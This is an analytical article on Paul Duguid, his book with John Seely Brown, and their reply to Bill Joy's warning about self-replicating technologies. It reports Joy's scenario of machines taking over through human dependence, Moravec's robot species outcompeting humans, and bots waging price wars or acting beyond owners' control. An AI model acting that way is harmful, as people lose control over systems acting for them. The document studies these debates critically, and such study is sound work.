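# Paul Duguid's reply to Bill Joy: can society restrain dangerous technology?

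## Paul Duguid, The Social Life of Information and Bill Joy's warning

Paul Duguid is a historian and social theorist who studies how people produce, judge and use information. He is best known for *The Social Life of Information*, which he wrote with John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and for the pair's part in a dispute with Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In April 2000, Joy warned in the magazine Wired that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could end humanity. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called on scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Within weeks, Brown and Duguid (2000) replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* that Joy had failed to take society into account.

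### Duguid's career

Duguid came to technology from literature, with a first degree in English literature and philosophy from Bristol University and a master's in English literature from Washington University in St. Louis, according to The Future of Print's *Paul Duguid Biographical Sketch* (2013). He then worked at the Institute for Research on Learning in Palo Alto, California, a non-profit laboratory that Xerox initially funded and Brown helped direct. The education researcher Roy Pea, who joined early, recalls that people there were working with the idea of "communities of practice", groups whose members learn a job by doing it together.

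Duguid was a consultant at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) from 1989 to 2001, according to the biographical note *Paul Duguid* (2007). His joint publications with Brown date back to 1989. *Paul Duguid*, a profile from the University of California research institute CITRIS, says he became interested during this period in how people reduce work and learning to "information", and in what they leave out when they do.

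When the reply to Joy appeared, Duguid was a research specialist in education at the University of California, Berkeley. By 2006 he was an adjunct professor in Berkeley's School of Information and taught courses on the quality and history of information (speaker's note, SSP, *Closing Keynote Address*, 2006). More than a decade later he was still arguing with the same opponents. In their course syllabus *The Information Society*, Duguid and Mathew (2017) asked students to examine a tradition of thought that pictures society as separate individuals exchanging information.

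His own research moved into business history. In *Developing the Brand*, Duguid (2003) argued that small firms in the alcohol trade helped to create modern brands before the big corporations that usually get the credit. In *French Connections*, Duguid (2009) showed that France had strong trademark law long before Britain and the United States, although historians had tended to assume the reverse. A trademark is a legal device for showing buyers who vouches for a product, and Duguid asked much the same question about digital sources in papers on peer production, *Limits of self-organization* (2006), and on Google Books. He also edited a large reference work, *Information* (2021), with Ann Blair and two other historians.

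### The argument of *The Social Life of Information*

*The Social Life of Information* came out in March 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom. In it, Brown and Duguid criticized people they called infoenthusiasts, who treat information as the answer to every problem. Infoenthusiasts see a library as a warehouse of information and a university as a supplier of it.

Their objection starts by comparing information with physical matter. During the industrial revolution people learned to process and transport atoms on an unprecedented scale, but nobody complained of drowning in atoms, because people encounter them as tables, buses and coffee mugs. Information likewise reaches people as stories or diagrams, usually through a newspaper, firm or school that gives them a reason to take it seriously. Without that form and source, the bits are hard to use and even harder to trust. Knowledge depends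 even more closely on people. In *On Learning and Knowledge*, an excerpt from the book, Brown and Duguid (2002) point out that it sounds natural to ask where some information is but odd to ask the same about knowledge, because knowledge normally belongs to somebody.

Brown and Duguid use "tunnel vision" to mean looking at a technology alone and missing the people and institutions around it. They introduce the term with a driver who sees only straight ahead while the passengers watch the car brush past cyclists and gateposts. A better example is the Berkeley colleague who told them that the university's digital library had put him in direct touch with information. His access depended on publishers, editors, referees, cataloguers, the designers of the computer system, and the students who scanned and shelved to pay for college, but he did not notice them because they did their jobs well.

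The strongest evidence in the book comes from copier repair. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at PARC, studied the technicians who serviced Xerox machines and compared their work with the company's description of it. In the company's account, the job was simple. A customer rang the service centre, the centre sent a technician, and the technician looked up the machine's error code and followed the instructions. *Balancing Act* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), an article adapted from the book, reports what Orr found. A large copier has many subsystems and ages in its own way, depending on heat, damp, dust and use, so technicians kept running into faults that the manual did not cover. They turned to each other for help. They met for breakfast before the first call of the day and traded problems, fixes and stories about difficult machines over cribbage and gossip.

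Orr watched one repair that took a whole afternoon. A recently installed copier had never worked properly, and it displayed a different error code every time it failed. The technician tried the official remedy for each code without success, then called in a specialist, who was baffled too. The two men ran the machine repeatedly, noted its state at each crash, and swapped stories about copiers that had behaved in similar ways. Late in the day, they used the crashes and the stories to work out an explanation that neither they nor the people who wrote the manual had known that morning. This led them to the repair, and the explanation became one of the stories the group shared to help with later repairs.

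Xerox's next step complicates the moral. Orr's group had about a dozen members, out of some 25,000 technicians worldwide, and a fix that one group discovered rarely reached another. So the company set up Eureka, a database of tips written by technicians and vetted by other technicians and engineers. The pilot group turned down an offer of payment, which they thought would encourage quantity over quality, and asked for their names on the tips instead. An engineer in Brazil was about to replace a colour machine at a cost of about $40,000 when he found a tip from Montreal and changed a 50-cent fuse. Brown and Duguid put the total saving at $100 million, but Brown was Xerox's chief scientist and Duguid a consultant to the firm, and they do not explain how the figure was calculated. Even if the true saving was a tenth of that, the technicians had written down a good deal of their know-how and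 sent it to strangers. They still had to judge which tips deserved trust, so the case supports the narrower claim well, that information needs a community to vet it.

The Internet has since given such communities far more room. Weinberger (2017), in *The social life of info*, looked back on the book after writing the introduction to its anniversary edition. He thought its central idea had become more clearly true with the rise of social networks, but he found Brown and Duguid "pretty sour" about the Net. He saw more people building knowledge together there than they did.

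Brown and Duguid use the word "endism" for the habit of predicting that a new technology will end an old institution. Their examples of supposedly doomed institutions include the press, the firm, the university, the city and the nation-state. They grant that many individual firms and newspapers will fail, but they deny that people with enough information will stop needing institutions.

Forecasters have also written off tools too early. Business Week predicted in 1975 that the paperless office was close, and five years later the futurist Alvin Toffler called making paper copies "primitive". Over the following decade, offices ran faster printers and copiers for longer hours and added another paper machine, the fax. People used paper not only to carry information, which the forecasters thought computers did better, but also to work and think together. Brown and Duguid had pursued this point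 in an earlier essay, *The social life of documents*. Martha Farnsworth Riche, in *Technology and People* (2000), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, observes that colleagues' comments in the margins of a well-thumbed document inspire a confidence that a clean electronic copy does not.

Riche was otherwise hard on the book. She thought Brown and Duguid listed the things technology cannot replace when they should have asked what people want, and so reached only the simple conclusion that the old tools have value. Her complaint is fair. People's attachment to paper is good evidence that it is useful to them, but we can't infer much from it about how long they will go on preferring it, since a forecast that failed in 1985 can come true forty years later.

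The forecasts about firms had more theory behind them. Brown and Duguid used the term "6-D vision" for predictions that extend trends such as demassification, decentralization and disintermediation (cutting out the go-between) in a straight line to their end. The prediction that firms would keep getting smaller drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who had explained in the 1930s why firms exist. Using a market takes effort, because somebody has to search, compare offers, draw up contracts and enforce them. An organisation will form where it can do these things more cheaply than individuals can. The business writers Larry Downes and Chunka Mui added that information technology keeps driving such costs down, and they derived a "Law of Diminishing Firms", which at its limit would leave no firms, only individuals trading with one another.

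Lawyers from the US Justice Department testified that 1998 would be the first year with two trillion dollars' worth of mergers, and seven of the ten largest mergers in history took place in its first six months. British Petroleum bought Amoco, and Exxon merged with Mobil. Brown and Duguid concede that some of this may have been old industries merging for protection, but AOL, Microsoft and Amazon were buying companies too. They argue that this happened because information technology can reward whoever already has a large network. Cheap communication also makes a large organisation easier to run from the centre. Harold Innis, an early theorist of communications, had noticed that the telegraph took away much of colonial administrators' independence, since officials in the capital no longer had to leave decisions to them.

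Brown and Duguid dispute the assumption that firm size changes in only one direction, and one year of mergers is enough evidence against it. The mergers cannot refute a claim about the long run, and Brown and Duguid do not propose a general law that firms grow.

Endism and 6-D vision rest on technological determinism, the belief that technology alone decides how society will turn out, so that anyone who understands the technology can predict the future. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their answer to Joy, Brown and Duguid (2001) observe that optimists and pessimists can share this belief. Both infer from the technology what must happen, and differ only over whether they like it. Most of the predictions in *The Social Life of Information*, including those about software agents (programs that act for a person or organisation), came from optimists, unlike Joy's.

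### Joy's warning

Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he had worked on Berkeley Unix and the Java programming language and had helped design three families of microprocessor. He tried out his warning in October 1999 in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the Academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). When the full essay followed in Wired, the reporter John Markoff (2000) presented it as a break with an industry that was usually optimistic and self-satisfied.

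Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil also gave him part of a forthcoming book, which included a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years. In Kaczynski's scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complicated to run without them and switching them off would be suicide. This happens without anyone handing power to the machines or the machines seizing it. Joy thought Kaczynski's crimes were murderous and insane, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

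Joy's case rests on two properties that the new technologies combine. One is self-replication, the ability of an organism, device or program to copy itself. Joy had worked for years on computer networks, where a program that copied itself out of control could at worst disable machines or bring down the network. An engineered organism or a molecular machine would do its damage in the physical world. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". The arithmetic supports him, since one bot that doubles thirty times becomes more than a billion. For nanotechnology he took his worst case from Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made the field famous. Drexler had described artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones, spread like pollen, and reduce the living world to dust in days. With genetic engineering, Joy feared a designed plague, which somebody might release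 by accident, in war or as an act of terror.

The other property is ease of access. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had also tended to be large. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, only knowledge, and anyone who has that knowledge can copy it. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The world would then have to restrain individuals as well as governments. A government has cities and leaders to lose, so other governments can threaten it or bargain with it, but neither method is much use against a single person with a grudge. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

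Each property makes the other more dangerous, because cheap access gives many people the means to do harm, and self-replication lets even a small group do harm far out of proportion to its size.

Joy did write a good deal about society, most of it bleak. In his account, institutions mostly speed up the development of dangerous technology. Governments had developed nuclear weapons largely in their own laboratories, but competing companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and he saw no profit in publicising the dangers. His history of the atomic bomb follows the same pattern. The physicists began work because they feared Hitler would get the weapon first, and they continued after Germany had surrendered. A 1946 plan for international control of nuclear technology failed, and by 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs.

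The argument about robots is the most speculative part of the essay. It rests on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power on a chip, which Joy had until recently expected to run out around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years, and that by 2030 people would be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought an intelligent robot might then be possible, and that it would be "only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. Joy took his reason for fearing such a species from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote that biological species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy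 and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

Neither step follows from computing power alone. A fast computer is not necessarily intelligent, and an intelligent robot would need materials, factories and energy to build another. Joy had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and he took this as a sign that intelligent machines would turn out worse than their makers hoped. It could equally be a sign that they would arrive late. For the size of the overall danger, he relied on other people's guesses. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, while Kurzweil thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. Nobody can check these estimates, but Joy's argument does not depend on them, because it requires only a serious chance of an irreversible loss.

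Joy considered other options before he proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. Some people wanted to colonise space, but he suspected that humanity would take its problems along. Drexler had proposed a shield of molecular machines, a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy answered that it might attack what it was supposed to protect, as immune systems sometimes do, and he doubted that anyone could build shields against engineered organisms or robots in time. He therefore proposed limits on "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which was hard for him because he professed a lifelong belief in the scientific search for truth.

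Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. It reasoned that they took enormous effort to create, but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them. International treaties followed, banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Applying this approach to the new technologies would require inspections of commercial laboratories and computer networks on a scale that nobody had attempted. Companies would worry about their secrets, and citizens about their privacy. Scientists would swear to something like the Hippocratic oath and would need the courage to report work that broke it, even if they suffered greatly for it.

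Giving up germ warfare is a weaker precedent than Joy suggests, because an army that does so keeps its other weapons, while a society that gave up genetic engineering would also lose medicines and crops. Joy says that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work, and by that rule his three technologies are close to the worst case. He still pressed for relinquishment because he could see no other restraint at work. He wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid thought they could find the restraints he believed were missing.

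## The reply: society shapes and slows technology

Brown and Duguid argued that people and institutions, such as protesters, regulators, courts and customers, can restrain technology. They first made the case in The Industry Standard, a magazine about the Internet business, on 13 April 2000. The American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted the piece in its policy yearbook, and Albert Teich placed it directly after Joy's essay in a university textbook. Rebelsky (2014), in *Evolution of Technology (TEC 154 2014S)*, still listed the two together as readings for students at Grinnell College. The longer 2001 version repeats most of the first and also responds to Joy's main worry, self-replication, which the first hardly discussed.

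### Nuclear power and co-evolution

Their opening example is the nuclear power plant in every home, which futurists of the 1950s expected but which never arrived. The idea was already around in 1940, when R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, wrote in Collier's magazine that uranium-235 would soon heat and light people's houses. He predicted that a plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car, though people would make most journeys by family rocket. He expected these changes to do away with class, cities and nations. A 1945 book discussed how carmakers would replace the 30 million cars then on American roads with atomic ones, although nobody had developed an atomic car engine.

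Brown and Duguid argue that such forecasts left out everyone except the engineers. Environmentalists and antinuclear protesters campaigned, scientists raised concerns, regulators intervened, and governments signed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 alarmed people who lived nearby. As late as 1974, experts predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. In the longer version, Brown and Duguid add that coal and gas producers had their own interests to protect, and that many countries adopted nuclear power mainly because others had, so society sometimes sped up its adoption.

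The example treats two separate failures as one. Social restraint is a fair explanation for the missing power stations, although cost mattered too. It is a poor explanation for the lack of household reactors, because nobody ever had a working model to protest against. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, dismissed nuclear cars and aeroplanes in 1945, long before there was an antinuclear movement, presumably on engineering grounds.

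Joy could also answer that nuclear power was unusually easy to slow down. A power station is expensive, takes years to build and is easy for regulators and protesters to find. His main point about the new technologies was that they would need no such facilities. Brown and Duguid deal with the lone attacker in a footnote. They accept that someone like Kaczynski, who has cut himself off from other people, can pose a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy disputes that qualification, and they give no argument for it in the footnote.

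The nuclear example illustrates the general claim that technology and society co-evolve, meaning that each drives and restrains change in the other. Gunpowder, the printing press and the railway changed society profoundly, while governments, courts, professions and markets changed how people used them. Brown and Duguid also give a smaller example. The makers of the PalmPilot, a pocket organiser, and the Game Boy kept their devices simple because most users have little patience. Simplicity attracted many users, so anyone who got stuck could ask a friend, which made the devices even easier to use.

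Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of modern computing, had used the same word but reached a gloomier conclusion. He thought technology had recently begun "erupting" while society fell behind. Brown and Duguid object that this view assumes technology develops by a logic of its own, but it doesn't have to. Technology and society can influence each other constantly even if technology changes much faster, and Joy's argument requires only that difference in speed.

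### Modified crops and nanotechnology

Genetic engineering was their most topical evidence, because public opinion had turned against it within about a year. In early 1999 the big agricultural companies seemed to face few obstacles. By April 2000 the grain trader Cargill faced protests in poor countries against its patents, Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and consumers were boycotting genetically modified food.

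By the time of the longer version, the industry also faced a problem with StarLink, a modified corn that had turned up where it was not supposed to be. Grain merchants turned away carloads that might contain traces of it. Aventis CropScience had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, but dealing with the contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions. A former head of biotechnology strategy at Monsanto blamed the industry's troubles on its own "arrogance and incompetence". Brown and Duguid thought the argument had moved from what companies could do to what they should do, and that nobody who looked only at the technology would have predicted this.

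Brown and Duguid were right about that, but the protesters relied on pressure that works on companies, because a firm that sells food needs people to buy it. Joy feared a designed plague, and somebody who releases one on purpose has no customers to lose. The backlash also followed what people disliked, which may or may not be what is most dangerous. Brown and Duguid concede that accidents and deliberate misuse remain possible, and say only that these are "probably not threats that endanger humanity's existence".

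Brown and Duguid treat nanotechnology differently, because in 2000 there was almost nothing to restrain. Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle had worked with them at Xerox PARC, building design software and simulating molecular machines. Brown and Duguid accept that the simulations proved such machines possible in theory, but nobody had explained in any detail how to get from a simulation to a working device.

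Brown and Duguid accuse futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", by which they mean taking one step and treating all the later ones as trivial. They say Joy does this when he goes from genetic engineering to a plague, from simulations to runaway nanomachines, and from peptides (short chains of amino acids) that copy themselves to a species of robots. In the longer version of the reply, they add that Stuart Kauffman, whose article on the peptides Joy seems to have relied on, was not sure whether the finding was "a mere curiosity or seminal".

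This is a good objection to anyone who gives a date. It is weaker against Joy's proposal, because he wanted scientists to stop before they worked out how to build the technology, and a technology is easiest to give up when it exists only on paper. Brown and Duguid drew a milder lesson from the crop companies' mistakes, that planners should consult and educate the public early. Some of this had begun. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had written safety guidelines modelled on the National Institutes of Health's guidelines for genetic research. In September 2000 a National Science Foundation workshop in Washington discussed the social effects of nanotechnology. It fell far short of consulting the public, but it led to a 280-page report, according to the Foresight Institute's *NSET releases report on societal implications of nanotechnology*.

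### What a replicator depends on

The longer version adds the argument that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. Brown and Duguid describe a tropical seaweed that escaped from aquarium outlets and was spreading over the sea floor off France and California. It spread because the conditions there suited it and it had no predators. Unlike the native seaweeds it displaced, people can organise against an invader. They can't always attack it directly, but they can often change the conditions it needs.

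Public health has long worked this way. People learned to wash their hands and to stop spitting in the street, and governments made rules about burial and the reporting of infectious disease. The main strategy against AIDS was to change the behaviour that spread the virus. Computer users can protect their machines or, at worst, disconnect them. In 2000 the "I love you" virus spread around the world from a student's computer in Manila by tempting people to open a message, but the same network carried the remedy and helped investigators trace the source. Brown and Duguid think laboratories are similar, because researchers compete and collaborate so closely that they constantly watch one another's work.

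They rely on Merkle for their argument about artificial replicators. He said that such systems work only in carefully controlled surroundings. A machine that copies itself is hard to build even in a laboratory, and one that could do so in a field or a river would be far harder. The first such machines would therefore be feeble, and people could control them through their surroundings.

This is the best part of the reply, and it gives a real reason to doubt that nanomachines would escape by accident. It is much less reassuring about germs. A modified virus inherits the adaptability that Merkle's machines lack, and the environment it needs is the human body. Brown and Duguid say that the first requirement for a new virus is not being too efficient, since a virus that kills its host destroys the environment it lives in. That explains which viruses last, but somebody who builds one as a weapon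 may not care whether it lasts, and it can kill a great many people before it dies out.

They admit that their own remedy has drawbacks. DDT destroyed the environment of malarial mosquitoes but also did lasting damage to other species. Doctors struggle to rid a body of cancer without destroying it.

### Malthus and the self-unfulfilling prophecy

Two centuries earlier, the English economist Thomas Malthus had worried about the self-replication of people. He argued that population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically. If population doubles every 25 years, it doubles eight times in two centuries and ends up 256 times as large. If food production rises every 25 years by the amount of the first harvest, it ends up nine times as large. World population had actually grown about sixfold by 2000, and Brown and Duguid present the gap between 256 and six as an error caused by tunnel vision.

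The comparison is unfair to Malthus. The figure of 256 was for unchecked growth, and he thought shortage would always check it, as a passage that Brown and Duguid quote in a note makes clear. A sixfold population would fit within his ninefold supply of food. His mistake was about what limits family size. He thought that little except the difficulty of getting food kept people from having large families, which would mean that the poorest countries have the smallest families. Brown and Duguid point out in the same note that roughly the opposite is true.

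In the first version, Brown and Duguid also call Malthus's warning a self-unfulfilling prophecy, one that proves false because people heed it and act. They say the same of H. G. Wells's fear that technology was outrunning society, and suggest that Joy belongs in the same group. But they do not say what anyone did because of Wells. And in the longer version, Malthus's prediction failed because farming became more productive and industrial towns reduced both the need for large families and the expectation of having them, and neither change was a response to his warning.

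Malthus's reasoning helped to justify the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, which is why the longer version quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that the Malthusian view "has much blood on its hands". Brown and Duguid worry that an exaggerated threat could again make civil liberties look like a luxury. This worry applies directly to Joy's plan for inspections, but it doesn't establish whether he was exaggerating.

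By the end, the longer version uses Oppenheimer as its example of a self-unfulfilling prophet. He is a better example, since his warnings about nuclear weapons did reach governments and the public. Even so, a warning can have the wrong effect. Brown and Duguid cite Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt as an early call for watchfulness about nuclear technology, but Roosevelt's government responded to it by starting the work that led to the bomb.

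If warnings protect people only when people act on them, an essay that tells readers to calm down could do harm. Brown and Duguid answer that despair does harm too. They think Joy may be "unintentionally disarming" society by describing a danger so large, and remedies so slight, that people give up. This psychological claim is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it. Their own readers could easily take away only the reassurance. The Foresight Institute's *Xerox PARC's JSB on nanotechnology* recommended the first version of their essay and emphasized the sentence saying that nobody had a route to practical systems.

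It is also hard to know afterwards who was right. Brown and Duguid credit planned action with averting the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. But the New Year would also have passed quietly if the danger had been small all along. The same uncertainty will apply to many other disasters that don't happen.

A list of failed forecasts also cannot show that the next one will fail. One of Brown and Duguid's better examples is the prediction that the Internet would free people to leave firms and work for themselves. American self-employment outside farming instead fell between 1994 and 1999, the first drop over a five-year span since 1960. But anyone can assemble such a list by leaving out the forecasts that came true. For human extinction the record is worthless, because nobody would be here to count the forecasts if one had come true.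 Brown and Duguid accept that society cannot ignore a prophecy because earlier ones were wrong, and they write that it must take "the necessary action to prove them wrong".

### New institutions

Brown and Duguid contrast their approach with Joy's hope that principled scientists would refuse dangerous work. They see that hope as reflecting the individualism of the computer industry, which tended to regard institutions as relics. They point out that Joy himself, once alarmed, sought out other scientists and philosophers to talk to.

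Brown and Duguid take the United States around 1900 as their model, drawing on *Bowling Alone*, the political scientist Robert Putnam's book about the decline of American community life. In the late nineteenth century, new industries and mass migration filled badly built and badly governed cities with people who had left their old communities. Over the following years, Americans passed antitrust laws and founded the Red Cross, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the Sierra Club and many other associations. The early atomic age also produced new institutions, including the Atomic Energy Commission. Brown and Duguid want people to put as much energy into inventing institutions as they put into technology. They add that institutions' slowness, which people criticise, can be useful when speed is part of the danger.

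They make Joy sound more individualist than he was. He asked for an oath, but he also wanted inspections and took international treaties as his precedent. Both sides therefore wanted strong new institutions, but they disagreed over whether these should forbid whole lines of research or steer them. The historical models also came after harm had occurred. Americans reformed their cities after the cities had become unhealthy, and Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, the year after Hiroshima. Joy was writing about accidents that might leave nobody able to learn from them.

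Brown and Duguid say that the ties between people, technology and nature "do not guarantee humanity a secure future by any means", and that control will take difficult collective decisions and very hard work. In the first version, they thank Joy for warning of possible trouble when so many of his peers said there was none. In the longer version, they write that if society averts the disaster, that will only show Joy was right to raise the alarm.

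### Kurzweil and Dertouzos

Kurzweil, whose conversation had first frightened Joy, took a position between the two sides. He often defended Joy in public debates against people who thought the dangers were fantasy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a germ more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thought sceptics were wrong to assume that progress would continue at its present rate, because he believed it was exponential. This directly challenges the joke about counting, since a quantity that keeps doubling goes from one to a million in twenty steps. But the argument works only if the thing that doubles is what was missing. Faster computers would speed up simulations of a molecular machine without necessarily showing anyone how to build it.

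Kurzweil still rejected relinquishing whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a general trend towards smaller devices, with many separate projects and no centre to shut down. A ban, he said, would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists, while patients would lose treatments for cancer. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up specific things. Researchers would agree, for example, not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. In a design by Merkle, a machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them. This turns the dependence that Brown and Duguid had noticed into a safety rule, but Kurzweil admitted that it is impossible with living things.

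Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but the defences had largely worked. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers, without showing a calculation. He expected a far more intense response to anything that could kill on a large scale. He may be right, but victims of computer viruses have many chances to learn, and people can switch off a computer.

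Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected relinquishment because he thought nobody could foresee what a technology would do. His column *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) gives two examples from computing. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the Pentagon paid for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, to avoid buying more machines. Both were meant to save money but succeeded because they let people share information. Dertouzos doubted that people could say, even in 2000, whether the car had been good for society. He wanted to wait for evidence of danger and be ready to stop when the danger was imminent.

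If nobody can foresee a technology's harms, nobody can be sure it is safe, and with a technology that copies itself, it may be too late to act once the danger is imminent. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil replied that nobody has to predict every use of biotechnology to see the risk in every college laboratory being able to make a plague. Dertouzos answered that exponential change doesn't extend to the people who use the machines, whose needs have stayed the same for thousands of years. He supported much the same safeguards as Kurzweil, including ethical guidelines, regulation and computer-assisted surveillance, but called them partial remedies.

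Like Brown and Duguid, Dertouzos turned attention back to people. But where Brown and Duguid described people forming new associations and passing new laws, he saw people as hardly changing and found that reassuring. He wrote that people put a technology to good and evil uses in the same proportion as they are good or evil themselves. Joy could have accepted that and been just as worried, because he feared how much harm a single malicious person could do.

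## Can software agents take over human social roles?

The reply to Joy covers intelligent machines in a few paragraphs, which condense a chapter of the book. In *Agents and Angels*, Brown and Duguid asked how much of people's work software agents, or bots, could do. By 2000, bots were already cataloguing the Web for search engines, recommending books on Amazon and comparing prices. Forecasters expected much more. Paul Hoggdon predicted in the magazine *Direct Marketing* that by 2005 at least a quarter of people with a personal computer would let agents anticipate their needs. IBM researchers imagined billions of agents negotiating with one another.

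### Human words for programs

Brown and Duguid call themselves "great admirers" of bots but object to how people describe these programs. "Assistant", "broker" and "agent" are job titles, which suggest that either a person or a program could fill the post. Some writers also describe people as if they were programs. One definition puts humans, animals, robots and software in a single class of "goal pursuing agents". Bargaining then looks like processing offers, and whatever else people do when they bargain is easy to miss. In the preface to the 2002 edition, which Weinberger quotes, Brown and Duguid single out the idea that technology can "unproblematically replace the nuanced relations between people".

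To test a bot on a task it was built for, they tried Sherlock, a program on Apple's computers that sent a query to several search engines at once. They searched for "knobot", a term for a bot that gathers information. Sherlock quickly returned 51 results, and they spent about an hour checking them. Ten were duplicates. Eleven led to one document that its host's computers could not find, and 14 to a single page that had little to do with the word. Six more led to a dead link, a missing document or a page without the word. Two pages mentioned the word in passing, and four were glossaries. Only the remaining four led to anything substantial, two chapters of a Stanford report on how agents could improve searching.

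Brown and Duguid admit that one crude search proves little. Most of these faults came from poor indexing, which search companies have since greatly improved. In a note to the chapter, they add that the usual spelling was "knowbot" and that none of the 51 results led to it. A librarian might have asked whether they had the right word, but search engines now suggest spellings too.

### Recommending, comparing and negotiating

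Pattie Maes, who designed recommendation software at MIT, and two colleagues had divided a market bot's work into recommending products, comparing sellers and negotiating. Brown and Duguid found problems with bots doing all three.

A recommendation is worth having only if it serves the buyer. Amazon lost some of its customers' trust when they learned that publishers paid for some of its endorsements. American Airlines' reservation system supposedly found all available flights, but the airline had subtly weighted it towards its own. Few users understand the mathematics of such a system well enough to tell whether it is neutral, biased or serving somebody else's interests.

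Comparing prices works best when the goods are identical, so Brown and Duguid were not surprised that the Internet's first great shop sold books. A bot can rank prices much more easily than quality or service, so shops that spend money on quality or service lose business. Choosing on price alone may also cause problems later. Government agencies that awarded contracts to the lowest bidder often ended up with poor work, overruns and lawsuits. Users also struggle to check a bot's answer. Amazon offered to find the cheapest copy of an out-of-print book, but some customers complained that it often recommended a more expensive one, and they could not tell whether the program worked badly or was rigged.

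True negotiating bots did not yet exist. Brown and Duguid thought forecasters underestimated how hard they would be to build because they had a narrow idea of negotiation. People mostly negotiate over behaviour, usually without noticing. Strangers on a crowded pavement make way for each other without a word, and people in conversation hand over the turn with a glance or a rising tone. People also give up claims they are entitled to if insisting would damage a relationship they need.

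People change their goals as well. Jean Lave, an anthropologist at Berkeley, studied supermarket shoppers who set out with lists that looked like a bot's instructions and came back talking about best buys. While shopping, they kept changing their goals, preferences and even rules, because they were partly discovering what they wanted. A bot that efficiently followed the original list would miss these changes.

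Bots without such flexibility could damage a market. In experiments at IBM and MIT, they fought fierce price wars, drove out human suppliers and caused unmanageable swings in profits. This could happen because a seller that can change prices at no cost and considers only the next sale gains by slightly undercutting its rival, and the rival gains by doing the same. Brown and Duguid concluded that the slowness and inertia of human traders may help to keep markets stable. They mention in a note that cooperation among bots might calm the swings, though sellers who cooperate often do so to raise prices.

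### Orders, disobedience and blame

IBM's researchers compared an agent to an assistant told to do y whenever x happens. Brown and Duguid answer that nobody can write instructions for every circumstance, so people who delegate rely on good assistants to disobey sensibly. Trade union members can halt work by following the rules to the letter. Online share traders were finding out that a computer would execute their orders even in markets with too few buyers and sellers, when a wise broker would have held back. Following the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, Brown and Duguid argue that people learn this kind of judgement by taking part in social life, not from facts and rules.

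A more independent bot does not obey blindly, but its owner may not know what it did or why. When many bots deal with one another, even their programmers may be unable to work out what happened. Bots would then have "autonomy without accountability", while their owners "may have accountability without control". Brown and Duguid compare this to the collapses of Barings Bank and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital, whose investors understood little of what traders using complex mathematics and software were committing them to. The comparison also shows that the actions of human agents can be just as hard to understand.

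When Duguid advertised a car online in 1998, he got a friendly, misspelt message from "Dan", who recommended another website where he claimed to have sold his own. The return address was false, and Duguid and Brown concluded that Dan was probably a bot. They did not expect better encryption to solve such problems, because trust depends on institutions. People use a cash machine because they trust the bank and its regulators. They wanted bots to complement people as cash machines do, and remarked that we want cash machines to supply our money, not to spend it for us.

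### The forecast about ability

In their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid went beyond the chapter's doubts and made a bolder forecast. They wrote that bots were often inept at anything that called for judgement, discretion or tacit understanding, and that improvement would not necessarily make them more human. They said robots could not learn "in any significant way", so they would lack common sense for a long time, and computer science was "about as far as it ever was" from a machine with the language, learning, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They expected artificial life to remain more a metaphor for society than a threat to it, at least until machines could sing in a choir, survive a committee meeting, "engineer a cartel" and do several other things that people do together.

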